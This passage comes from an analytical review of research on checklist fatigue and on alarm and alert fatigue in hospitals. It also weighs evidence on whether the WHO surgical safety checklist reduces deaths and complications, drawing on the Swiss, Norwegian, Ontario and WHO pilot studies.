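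Later authors have repeated the warning without testing it. In *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, Conroy, Faught and colleagues (2023) tell American medical physicists that too many checklists could cause "checklist fatigue", but offer no data. They also suggest introducing a checklist in response to an incident, which is one way checks accumulate, though they recommend reviewing all checklists once or twice a year and retiring those no longer needed. Datt is more emphatic, calling checklist fatigue "a real thing", but cites only Grigg in support.

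The phrase combines at least four claims. Each could be true without the others, and each would need a different test.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| More checklists mean less care over each one | Staff do an existing checklist worse after their hospital adds another, while staff at similar hospitals that add nothing do not |
| Longer checklists mean more skipping | Of two similar groups of teams, the one with the longer version skips more of the items that both versions contain |
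| Staff come to resent the tool | Attitudes worsen as checks increase, and the people who become most resentful also become less careful |
| Repetition dulls attention | People catch fewer planted errors the more often they have used an unchanged checklist |

The claims also imply different remedies. Cutting a checklist from 28 items to 10 may help a team that runs out of time, but it won't necessarily help a nurse who recites the same 10 items six times a day.

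### A second briefing in three Swiss hospitals

Timm-Holzer and colleagues tested the claim that more checklists mean less care. They studied general surgery at two Swiss university hospitals and an urban hospital, which already used a time-out and were about to add a second briefing, called StOP?, during the operation. At a natural break between two stages, the surgeon tells the team the operation's status, the next objectives and any problems to expect, and then invites questions. The surgeon can hold several of these briefings, and announces at the end of the time-out when they will take place.

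The researchers thought that staff might see the new briefing as one more demand and hurry through the time-out, or that the briefing might improve the time-out by reminding them why the team needs to talk.

Work psychologists observed 371 planned operations in the nine months before the hospitals introduced StOP? and the nine months after. Teams held a time-out in 366 of them. The observers could score completeness, the share of the hospital's mandatory items that somebody mentioned, in 356 operations (154 before the change and 202 after). They also rated the team's engagement, the pace, the social climate and the noise on five-point scales.

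| Hospital | Mandatory items | Completeness before | Completeness after | Engagement before | Engagement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| C | 3 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| All | | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.78 | 4.04 |

Overall, the time-outs became more complete, and observers rated them as more engaged, less rushed and less noisy. The averages in the last row slightly understate the change because the mix of hospitals differed between the two periods. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated improvements of about 0.05 in completeness and 0.35 in engagement. These gains from the new briefing were modest, and smaller than the differences between hospitals.

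The number of mandatory items that Hospital C's teams mentioned rose from about 2.6 to 2.8 out of three, but their engagement hardly changed, and the rating for social climate fell from 4.7 to 4.44. Timm-Holzer and colleagues suggest that the first rating was unusually high and the second was closer to normal. That is plausible, but irritation with the new briefing could have produced the same drop.

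### How much the Swiss result can bear

Several scores were already close to the maximum, which the researchers give as the reason Hospital C's engagement did not improve. This ceiling effect limits what the study can show about the benefits of a second briefing, but it hardly affects the study's ability to detect fatigue, since a score of 0.99 still has plenty of room to fall. Completeness did not fall at any of the three hospitals.

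The small number of mandatory items is a more serious weakness. Hospital B had only two, the patient's identity and the planned procedure, which teams in Copenhagen, Colorado and Basel also nearly always confirmed. A tired team might well drop the other items before these two. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with all six items on the lists at B and C and got very similar results.

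The study compared two periods and had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals between those periods could have affected the time-outs. The observers knew whether StOP? was in use, which could have influenced their impressions of engagement. But neither they nor the surgical teams knew that the researchers would use the ratings to look for checklist fatigue. It is also easier to judge whether somebody mentioned the antibiotics than whether a team seemed committed.

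Training is the most likely alternative explanation. Surgeons received individual instruction in how to lead the new briefing, other staff received information about it, and there were regular refreshers. This may have reminded people to communicate better at the time-out too, which could have hidden some fatigue. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train some teams without giving them the extra briefing, and follow the teams for longer than nine months in case the effect of the training fades while the extra work continues.

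The study tested only one addition, at three hospitals where the load was fairly light and there was no formal sign-out. StOP? was quick and covered what was happening in the operation, not facts the team had already confirmed. Timm-Holzer and colleagues conclude that a single briefing did not overload anyone, but they don't claim that a hospital can keep adding checks without harm. A nurse who already completes a dozen forms per shift is in a different position from a surgeon who goes from one briefing to two.

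### How well the evidence supports each claim

The Swiss study is the most direct evidence on the claim that more checklists mean less care over each one, and it is evidence against the claim. The evidence for the claim is mostly anecdotal. Provan describes companies that required a permit for dangerous jobs and then extended the rule to every job, so that workers had five or ten times as many permits to fill in. The workers became very efficient at filling them in and, according to Provan, stopped treating the truly dangerous jobs differently. This fits the claim, but Provan gives no measurements.

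One precaution can weaken another even when staff are not tired of either. *Determinants of (over)use and de-implementation of low-value infection prevention practices*, a review of hospital practices, notes that wearing gloves too often may make staff less likely to clean their hands. People who feel protected by gloves may see less need to wash, and that would be true even if the hospital had no other rules.

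Length seems to matter less than how a team uses the list. The Swiss hospital with 11 mandatory items had more complete time-outs than the other two, which had two or three. Its nurses read each item aloud and the person responsible answered, while at the other two the surgeon led and spoke mainly with the anaesthetist. The teams that Yoong and colleagues observed covered nearly all of a 19-item time-out, but the Copenhagen teams said fewer than half of eight items. The hospitals also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show that length is harmless.

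Resentment is easy to find among the respondents to Halligan's survey and the French surgical staff. But nobody seems to have followed the same staff as their hospital added checks, so we don't know whether resentment grows with the number of checks. Resentment isn't universal either, since nearly all the staff in the Ghanaian survey considered the surgical checklist necessary.

Repetition plausibly dulls attention, and a few people have described this in themselves. Datt admits to ticking items without attending to them, "Especially when I have time", and to a habit of memorising the list. Familiarity can explain lapses that happen when there is time to spare, which overload can't.

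Provan describes a mine where workers filled in a card before each job to identify hazards. Managers were pleased with the system because everyone completed the cards. Provan and the company went through a month's cards, about 8,000, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day it was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and from then on ticked that everything was fine.

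The cards were plainly not working, but it is less clear that repetition was the cause. The workers may have ticked them just as carelessly in the first week, especially if reporting a broken machine never got it repaired. To show that repetition was the cause, researchers would need evidence that workers had once filled in the cards more carefully. They have come closer to measuring the effect of repetition with hospital alarms, because they can count how many a nurse has heard and time the response to the next one.

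## Alarm and alert fatigue compared with checklist fatigue

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or oxygen level passes a set limit, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Alarm fatigue is when staff respond to these alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Alert fatigue is when they respond this way to warnings on a screen, such as a message that the drug a doctor is about to prescribe may react badly with another.

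Researchers have studied alarm and alert fatigue for longer than checklist fatigue, but the evidence is thinner than the popularity of the terms suggests. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition. In most of these publications, researchers gave staff a questionnaire, and only six used observation or direct measurement. The reviewers' working definition includes "gradual desensitization", which is one of several competing explanations for why people stop responding to alarms.

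### 187 alarms per bed per day

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 were audible. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

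Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems, using the full heart tracing and, when necessary, the patient's blood pressure and oxygen signals. They found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak heart signal set off 45% of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, so were about 80% of the other patients' alarms.

A true alarm may also need no response. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill if it continues, but guidelines do not call for drug treatment if it stops within 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for this rhythm, and 12 of them were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more.

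Many researchers count actionable alarms, meaning those that require someone to intervene. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (2025) reports that under 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of those short alarms probably needed no action, though a short alarm is not always a false one.

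### Why rare events make most alarms false

Even a good monitor will give mostly false alarms if the events it detects are rare. Suppose it assesses 10,000 ten-minute periods of care, and a dangerous event occurs in 20 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous events that set off an alarm, is 95%, so it catches 19. Its false-alarm rate, the share of uneventful periods that set off an alarm, is 2%, so the 9,980 uneventful periods produce about 200 false alarms. A nurse hears about 219 alarms, of which 19, or about 9%, signal a dangerous event.

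The share of alarms that matter is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate. The table shows how this share changes when one of the three numbers changes.

| Monitor and patients | Alarms | Alarms that matter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 219 | 19 | 9% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 220 | 20 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate halved to 1% | 119 | 19 | 16% |
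| Dangerous events ten times as common | 386 | 190 | 49% |

Better sensitivity hardly reduces the share of alarms that are false. Monitoring only patients who are likely to deteriorate reduces it most, because this raises the base rate of deterioration. In this example, 91% of the alarms are false although the false-alarm rate is 2%, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The 88.8% "false positive rate" that Drew and colleagues report is the share of alarms that were false, so it corresponds to the 91%.

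*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a proposal for an AI system that would warn intensive care staff about patients, uses similar arithmetic to set a limit on alerts in advance. If a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day and 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If one alert in five is actionable, about five of those six are useless. The paper proposes that staff first agree how many alerts they will tolerate, and that the designers then choose a threshold that stays within that limit.

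### Do nurses slow down?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure responses to them. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia studied how the two were related in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared this time with the number of alarms needing no action that the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

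| Unit | Earlier alarms that needed no action | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Response estimated by the statistical model (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

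In intensive care, the pattern is what alarm fatigue would produce. On the ward it is less clear. The model's estimate of response time doubles, but the median response after 80 or more alarms was the quickest of the three exposure groups. The slowdown in that group was among the slowest quarter of responses, which took almost an hour or longer. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was. A nurse may have responded late because another patient needed help, or because she knew that this child kept kicking off the sensor.

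The group then ran a larger study on one inpatient unit, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. After adjustment for other factors, the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The second study did not include intensive care, so it casts doubt only on the first study's result for ward nurses.

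Response times did vary with other factors. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and those with more than two in 10.6. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms, and took about twice as long when the child's family was in the room. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, adds that responses got slightly slower with each hour of a shift. It also reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which suggests that they are good at predicting which alarms matter, though that average comes from 50 alarms at most.

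*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms recorded over two months at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a milder one. Based on the estimated trends, 50 extra alarms an hour would add less than half a second to the time for severe alarms and about ten seconds to the time for milder ones. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard, but staff in these departments seem to have let minor alarms wait without neglecting severe ones.

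### Warnings that doctors click away

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug warnings, a rate too low to fall much further, so the useful results concern the reminders.

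Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so if a clinician who gets three per visit accepts 20%, one who gets four would accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple theory of overload. The researchers suspect that these clinicians' patients were different.

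The study compares clinicians with one another, so it can't show that extra reminders changed anyone's behaviour. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders when they had overridden the first one, and 52% when they had accepted it. This difference may not reflect fatigue, because a doctor whose patient has refused a vaccine has good reason to dismiss the reminder again. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out more generally that an override may be a justified decision and should not in itself count as fatigue or inattention.

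*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), a newer study of a single kind of warning, found much higher acceptance. It covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 96% when the patient had not. They probably inferred from past use that the patient could tolerate the drug, which made the warning less useful.

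### Distrust, overload or habit

People might stop responding to alarms because they have learned that the alarms are usually wrong, because they have too much to do, or because any repeated signal loses its effect. If distrust is the cause, people should respond more often when a larger share of alarms matter, however many alarms there are. If overload is the cause, people should respond more slowly when they are busy, even if every alarm is true. If repetition alone is the cause, which is called habituation, responses should fade over time even when people are not busy and the alarms are reliable.

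Distrust has the best laboratory support as an explanation for alarm fatigue. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true and the person answers a quarter at random, three-quarters of the real emergencies get no response. In a review of the research, *Alarm system management*, Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) found that response was most often linked to how informative the alarms were. They found no good support for a direct effect of the total number of alarms.

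Nurses do better than the laboratory subjects because they can use the type of alarm and what they know about the patient. They respond quickly to alarms for lethal rhythms, although in San Francisco 67% of the alarms for a stopped heart and 87% of those for ventricular tachycardia were false. Distrust alone would slow their response, so they presumably hurry because ignoring a true alarm could be fatal.

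The difference between nurses with one patient and nurses with several is evidence for overload, although a nurse with one patient is also likely to be closer to the bed. Ancker and colleagues' null result for visits per year is weak evidence against overload, since an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was. Overload and exposure to alarms are also hard to separate. In *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments* (2026), staff who rated their workload as high also tended to rate their alarm workload as high (correlation 0.53).

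The evidence for habituation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline in only one, for flu vaccination. That decline probably reflected patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of the painkiller warnings was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

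Hospital staff describe dismissing alerts by reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors who get used to overriding false alerts may overlook a true one. But this habit can start as reasonable distrust. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the hospital's alerts were ineffective, so "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

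### What carries over to checklists

An alarm interrupts someone who is doing something else, possibly in another room, whereas a team starts a checklist itself at a planned moment. Response times therefore have no real equivalent in checklist research. A nurse who responds late to an alarm still comes to look, but a team may run a time-out on schedule without checking anything.

Software alerts resemble checklists more closely than alarms do, because a user can dismiss them with one click without reading them. But a doctor who overrides an alert records a refusal, while a nurse who ticks a skipped item falsely records that the check took place. Override rates are therefore not a valid proxy for rates of hollow compliance.

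Distrust is the part of alarm fatigue that applies least to checklists. A false alarm gives wrong information, but the usual answer to a checklist item, "yes, fine", is normally true. Objections during a time-out also seem reliable, since nobody in the Mainz planted-error test objected to a correct detail. Staff therefore have no reason to dismiss a colleague's objection as a false alarm.

Surgical teams have reason to expect that a time-out will find nothing. Suppose that 20 operations in 10,000 have a serious error that a time-out could reveal, the same base rate as in the monitor example, and that teams catch 54% of them, as in Mainz. They would make about 11 useful objections, fewer than one per 900 time-outs. The nurse with the monitor would find a real emergency about once in 12 alarms. If people adjust their effort to how often they find a problem, fatigue could affect checklists more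 than alarms. But the real rate varies. At the hospital where teams stopped ten of 166 time-outs over a safety concern, it was about one in 17.

The alarm studies can't show whether rarely finding anything useful is enough on its own to make people pay less attention. Most of the alarms that needed no action were also noisy, disruptive and often wrong, and any of those properties could make people stop responding. Checklists also rarely turn up anything useful, but they mostly don't give false information.

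Overload probably reduces compliance with checklists as well as responses to alarms, though not necessarily by the same amount. A nurse with several patients is slower to reach an alarm, and the Tunisian hospital's staff used the surgical checklist less at night and in emergencies. But the 30% fall for each extra reminder should not be applied to extra checklist items, because the only direct test of an added check, in three Swiss hospitals, found no such loss.

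The result for repeated reminders resembles the complaint that surgical teams confirm the same facts twice. But Copenhagen teams always confirmed the patient's identity aloud both times. If repetition does harm there, it must make people listen less carefully, which counting spoken items can't detect.

Nurses' skill at picking out the important alarms is unlikely to help with a checklist. They can recognize a lethal rhythm by the sound of its alarm, while the question "Which side are we operating on?" sounds the same whether the consent form is right or wrong. Staff can prioritize the items they consider risky, but they can't tell in advance which patient has the error.

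### A trial that could separate the causes

Researchers could settle much of this by planting errors for surgical teams to catch. They would randomly assign teams to a light or heavy load of checks, fixed or varied wording, and frequent or rare planted errors, then compare the share of errors each group caught. If a low rate of findings dulls attention, teams that meet errors often should catch a larger share of them, whatever their load. If overload is the problem, heavily loaded teams should catch a smaller share, mainly when they are busy. If habituation is the problem, teams with fixed wording should catch a smaller share as the months pass, even where errors are frequent.

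A trial would be difficult to run because errors must be rare in some of the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 54% to 44%, it would need about 390 planted errors in each of the two groups it compares, and more if teams at the same hospital behave alike. The Mainz surgeons planted one error in every 15 operations, so 390 errors would take about 5,900 operations. At one error in 100 operations, which is still probably far more often than serious errors occur naturally, 390 errors would take 39,000 operations. Simulated operations would be cheaper and safer, but an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce the effect of years of checks that found nothing.

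## Whether fuller checklist use changes patient outcomes

The largest studies disagree about how well the surgical checklist prevents deaths and complications. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, reported that the death rate fell by almost half in the WHO pilot in eight countries. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in Norway and found far fewer complications with the checklist. But Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found no significant change in deaths or complications after the province told hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist.

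| | WHO pilot | Norway | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 2 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 2,212 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 3,083 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Many people concluded that this compliance was hollow, given how much records elsewhere overstate what teams do.

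### The pilot, hospital by hospital

Each pilot hospital had a local leader, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector. Before starting, the leaders learned where their own hospitals were weakest. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time, counting sponges and confirming the patient and surgical site aloud. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in rich countries.

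| Hospital | All six steps done, before | After | Complications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| All | 34.2% | 56.7% | 11.0% | 7.0% |

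Even with the checklist, more than two in five patients missed at least one of the six steps. The hospitals that improved most on these steps did not have the largest falls in complications.

Hospital 5's improvement is easier to explain than Hospital 1's. Hospital 5 scored zero because staff almost never did the airway evaluation, but the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospital 1's teams were already doing nearly everything, yet its complications still fell by 40%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure whether teams held them. Something other than the checklist may instead have lowered the rate, and a comparison of two periods without a control group can't rule that out.

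Outcomes improved when the pilot hospitals introduced the checklist, but many teams didn't use it fully, so the pilot can't show that full use caused the improvement.

### What the Norwegian trial adds

Haugen and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but the starting dates are random. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. The staggered starts let the researchers partly separate the checklist's effect from other changes during those ten months.

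The result most often quoted is a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%. The second figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff recorded all three phases as done, leaving out 613 with a partial checklist and 207 with none. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate in the BMJ, David Urbach and Justin Dimick rightly object to this exclusion, because random starting dates give a fair comparison only if every patient after the start is counted. The exclusion exaggerated the effect, but the rate still fell to 12.4% when all 3,083 operations were included.

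By subtraction, about 15% of the omitted operations, those without a complete checklist, had complications, compared with 11.5% of operations with a complete checklist and 19.9% before the checklist was introduced. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), several of the pilot's researchers saw the larger benefit from complete checklists as a "dose effect". But more than half of the improvement also appeared in operations where staff did not complete the list. Partial use may have helped, or the patients may have been different. Orthopaedic operations, which had few complications, made up 33% of all operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a complete one. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and still found a large effect, though only in the operations with complete checklists.

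The trial covered five specialties in two hospitals, which is a small basis for a worldwide policy, but it is still better evidence than most. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covers 13 studies, none of them randomised.

### What Ontario's result rules out

Urbach and colleagues compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced the checklist with the fourth to sixth months afterwards. The odds of death were 9% lower in the later period, with a plausible range from 20% lower to 3% higher.

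Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the development of the WHO checklist, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small, pointing out that many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death. The study was indeed too small to reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%. For an 80% chance of detecting that, it would have needed about 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as it had. But it was easily large enough to detect a fall by half, and its range excludes a fall that large.

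The inclusion of low-risk operations doesn't explain the result either. The death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital, and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. These relative falls of 8% and 9% were similar to the fall for all patients, and neither was significant.

Two leaders of the pilot's Toronto site, Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, and two Scottish colleagues went further in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*. They took the study's P value of 0.07 to mean 93% confidence that 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. This is wrong, because the P value means that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Surgery also tends to get safer each year, so even a real fall of 9% might have had nothing to do with the checklist.

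### The case that Ontario's checklists were hollow

Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his view that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". The argument has two premises:

1. The checklist prevents deaths and complications when teams really use it.
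2. Most teams in Ontario recorded it without really using it.

If both are true, Ontario's requirement should have had little effect, which is what Urbach and colleagues found. But they would have found the same thing if every team had used the checklist conscientiously and it had done little good, so the result doesn't prove the premises.

Some direct evidence supports the second premise. Taylor and colleagues write that nobody audited the hospitals' reports. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, where some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. Leape noted that about 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, and took this as a sign that they had not worked with their staff to adapt it.

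Other evidence reflects less badly on Ontario's programme. Gawande describes it as weak and lacking team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that waited for the deadline. Above all, nobody published observations of what Ontario's teams did during those months, so the premise relies on what observers saw elsewhere.

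Ontario's death rate fell by 8.5%, from 0.71% to 0.65%. If real use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the pilot, and hollow use does nothing, that fall would mean that teams really used the checklist in about 18% of operations. At the most favourable end of the plausible range, a 20% fall, the figure would be about 43%. Both figures are plausible, since observers in Copenhagen, Belgium and Australia saw teams complete between 27% and 47% of the items. Hollow use could therefore explain Ontario's result, but so could a checklist that prevents only one death in twelve when every team really uses it.

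Urbach's team prefers the simpler explanation that the checklist might not work, and in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) they complain that few of their critics considered this possibility. They argue that Canadian hospitals had required many of the checklist's items for years, so there was little left to gain. They also doubt that any checklist could halve deaths, because earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of them. The pilot's results for rich countries fit a smaller effect. The death rate there fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

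### Do patients with complete checklists do better?

If the first premise is right, patients should do better when teams complete the checklist, and several studies have found that they do. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) compared deaths among 25,513 adults at a Dutch university hospital before and after the hospital introduced the checklist. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death fell by 15%. The odds were 56% lower than before when the checklist was complete (odds ratio 0.44) and slightly higher when it was partly complete (1.09) or not used (1.16), though either increase could be due to chance.

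A study of 6,714 surgical admissions at five hospitals in England found a similar pattern for complications. Teams completed at least one phase of the checklist in 96.7% of cases but all three in only 62.1%. Complications were less common when the checklist was complete (11.2% compared with 16.9%), and the benefit was mostly confined to patients whose teams had done all three phases (odds ratio 0.57). The researchers estimated that completing the checklist in every case would prevent 14% of complications. They found no effect on deaths.

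An international study of about 45,000 patients found the opposite pattern. Patients whose teams used a checklist had half the odds of dying in hospital, but just as many complications. Checklists could save lives this way by helping teams treat complications, but they are unlikely to do that in one set of hospitals while preventing complications, and not deaths, in another. The researchers warned that hospitals where checklists are routine may simply give better care.

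None of these studies measured attention. The study of 591 operations that scored purposeful completion comes closest, but it found only a small difference, and it measured delays rather than harm. According to OR Manager's summary, most of the delays were due to missing or faulty equipment. Poor organisation in an operating room might well cause both missing equipment and rushed checks.

### How a useless checklist could seem to halve deaths

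In emergencies, staff have less time for checks and more patients die. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, a study of urgent bowel surgery, notes that some staff object to using the checklist in emergencies because it might delay the operation. Fox News reported that van Klei's team found in their own data that critical patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to have a completed checklist.

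Suppose a checklist has no effect. A hospital performs 9,000 planned operations, in which 1% of patients die, and 1,000 emergency operations, in which 10% die. Staff complete the checklist in 70% of the planned operations and 30% of the emergencies.

| Checklist | Planned operations | Emergencies | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6,300 | 300 | 93 | 1.4% |
| Incomplete | 2,700 | 700 | 97 | 2.9% |

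Patients with a complete checklist die half as often, although the checklist did nothing for them.

Researchers can adjust for differences between patients if they know which ones were emergencies and how ill they were, but records rarely capture everything that made a case difficult. Urbach and colleagues quote odds ratios from the Dutch study of 0.23 for a complete checklist and 1.57 for none, presumably before full adjustment. Nobody had a checklist in the comparison period, so the lack of one can't explain why later patients without it did worse than patients in that period. Staff must have been skipping it for sicker patients. Adjustment brought the two ratios to 0.44 and 1.16, and nobody knows how much further they would move if researchers could measure every difference.

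Differences in how well teams run are an even harder problem, because no hospital database records them. A team whose members get on, arrive on time and have the right equipment will probably finish the checklist and probably also notice bleeding sooner.

Inaccurate records distort the comparison in the other direction. If nurses tick every box for checks that nobody did, the "complete" group includes patients who were not really checked, which makes a useful checklist look less effective than it is. The effect of real use could therefore be larger or smaller than these studies suggest.

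### Better programmes, better results?

Defenders of the checklist rely less on these comparisons than on results from places that introduced it with more support. In the BMJ debate, Alex Haynes and Gawande cite Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that promoted the checklist. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such change, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely cause. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the programme.

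In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme and did not fall at the others. Urbach and Dimick reply that the programme had no overall effect in the state and that hospitals that can finish such a programme differ from those that can't. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this. They say that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but that even those teams need a tool.

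Supporting staff doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching that covered 6,935 patients. The death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but infections did not change significantly overall or in any of the other six specialties. When researchers test that many outcomes, one may well improve by chance.

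### When "not done properly" explains every failure

A hospital's outcomes can count as evidence against a checklist only if someone has defined proper use beforehand. Otherwise, supporters can credit the checklist if outcomes improve after its introduction, and say that staff didn't do it properly if outcomes don't improve.

Leape and Gawande dismissed Ontario's figure of 98% because hospitals had reported it themselves. The Norwegian figure for complete use, 73%, also came from operating room staff, but checklist supporters used it as evidence of a dose effect. Self-reported compliance should be judged by the same standard in both studies, whether or not the result is welcome.

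Concern about hollow use predates the Ontario results, however, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse invented afterwards. Before the results were known, Marty Makary, a surgeon who had helped to develop the checklist, told Maclean's that if checklists became too burdensome, people would document them without using them. In the same article, Urbach predicted a smaller effect than the pilot's. Both predictions are compatible with what happened.

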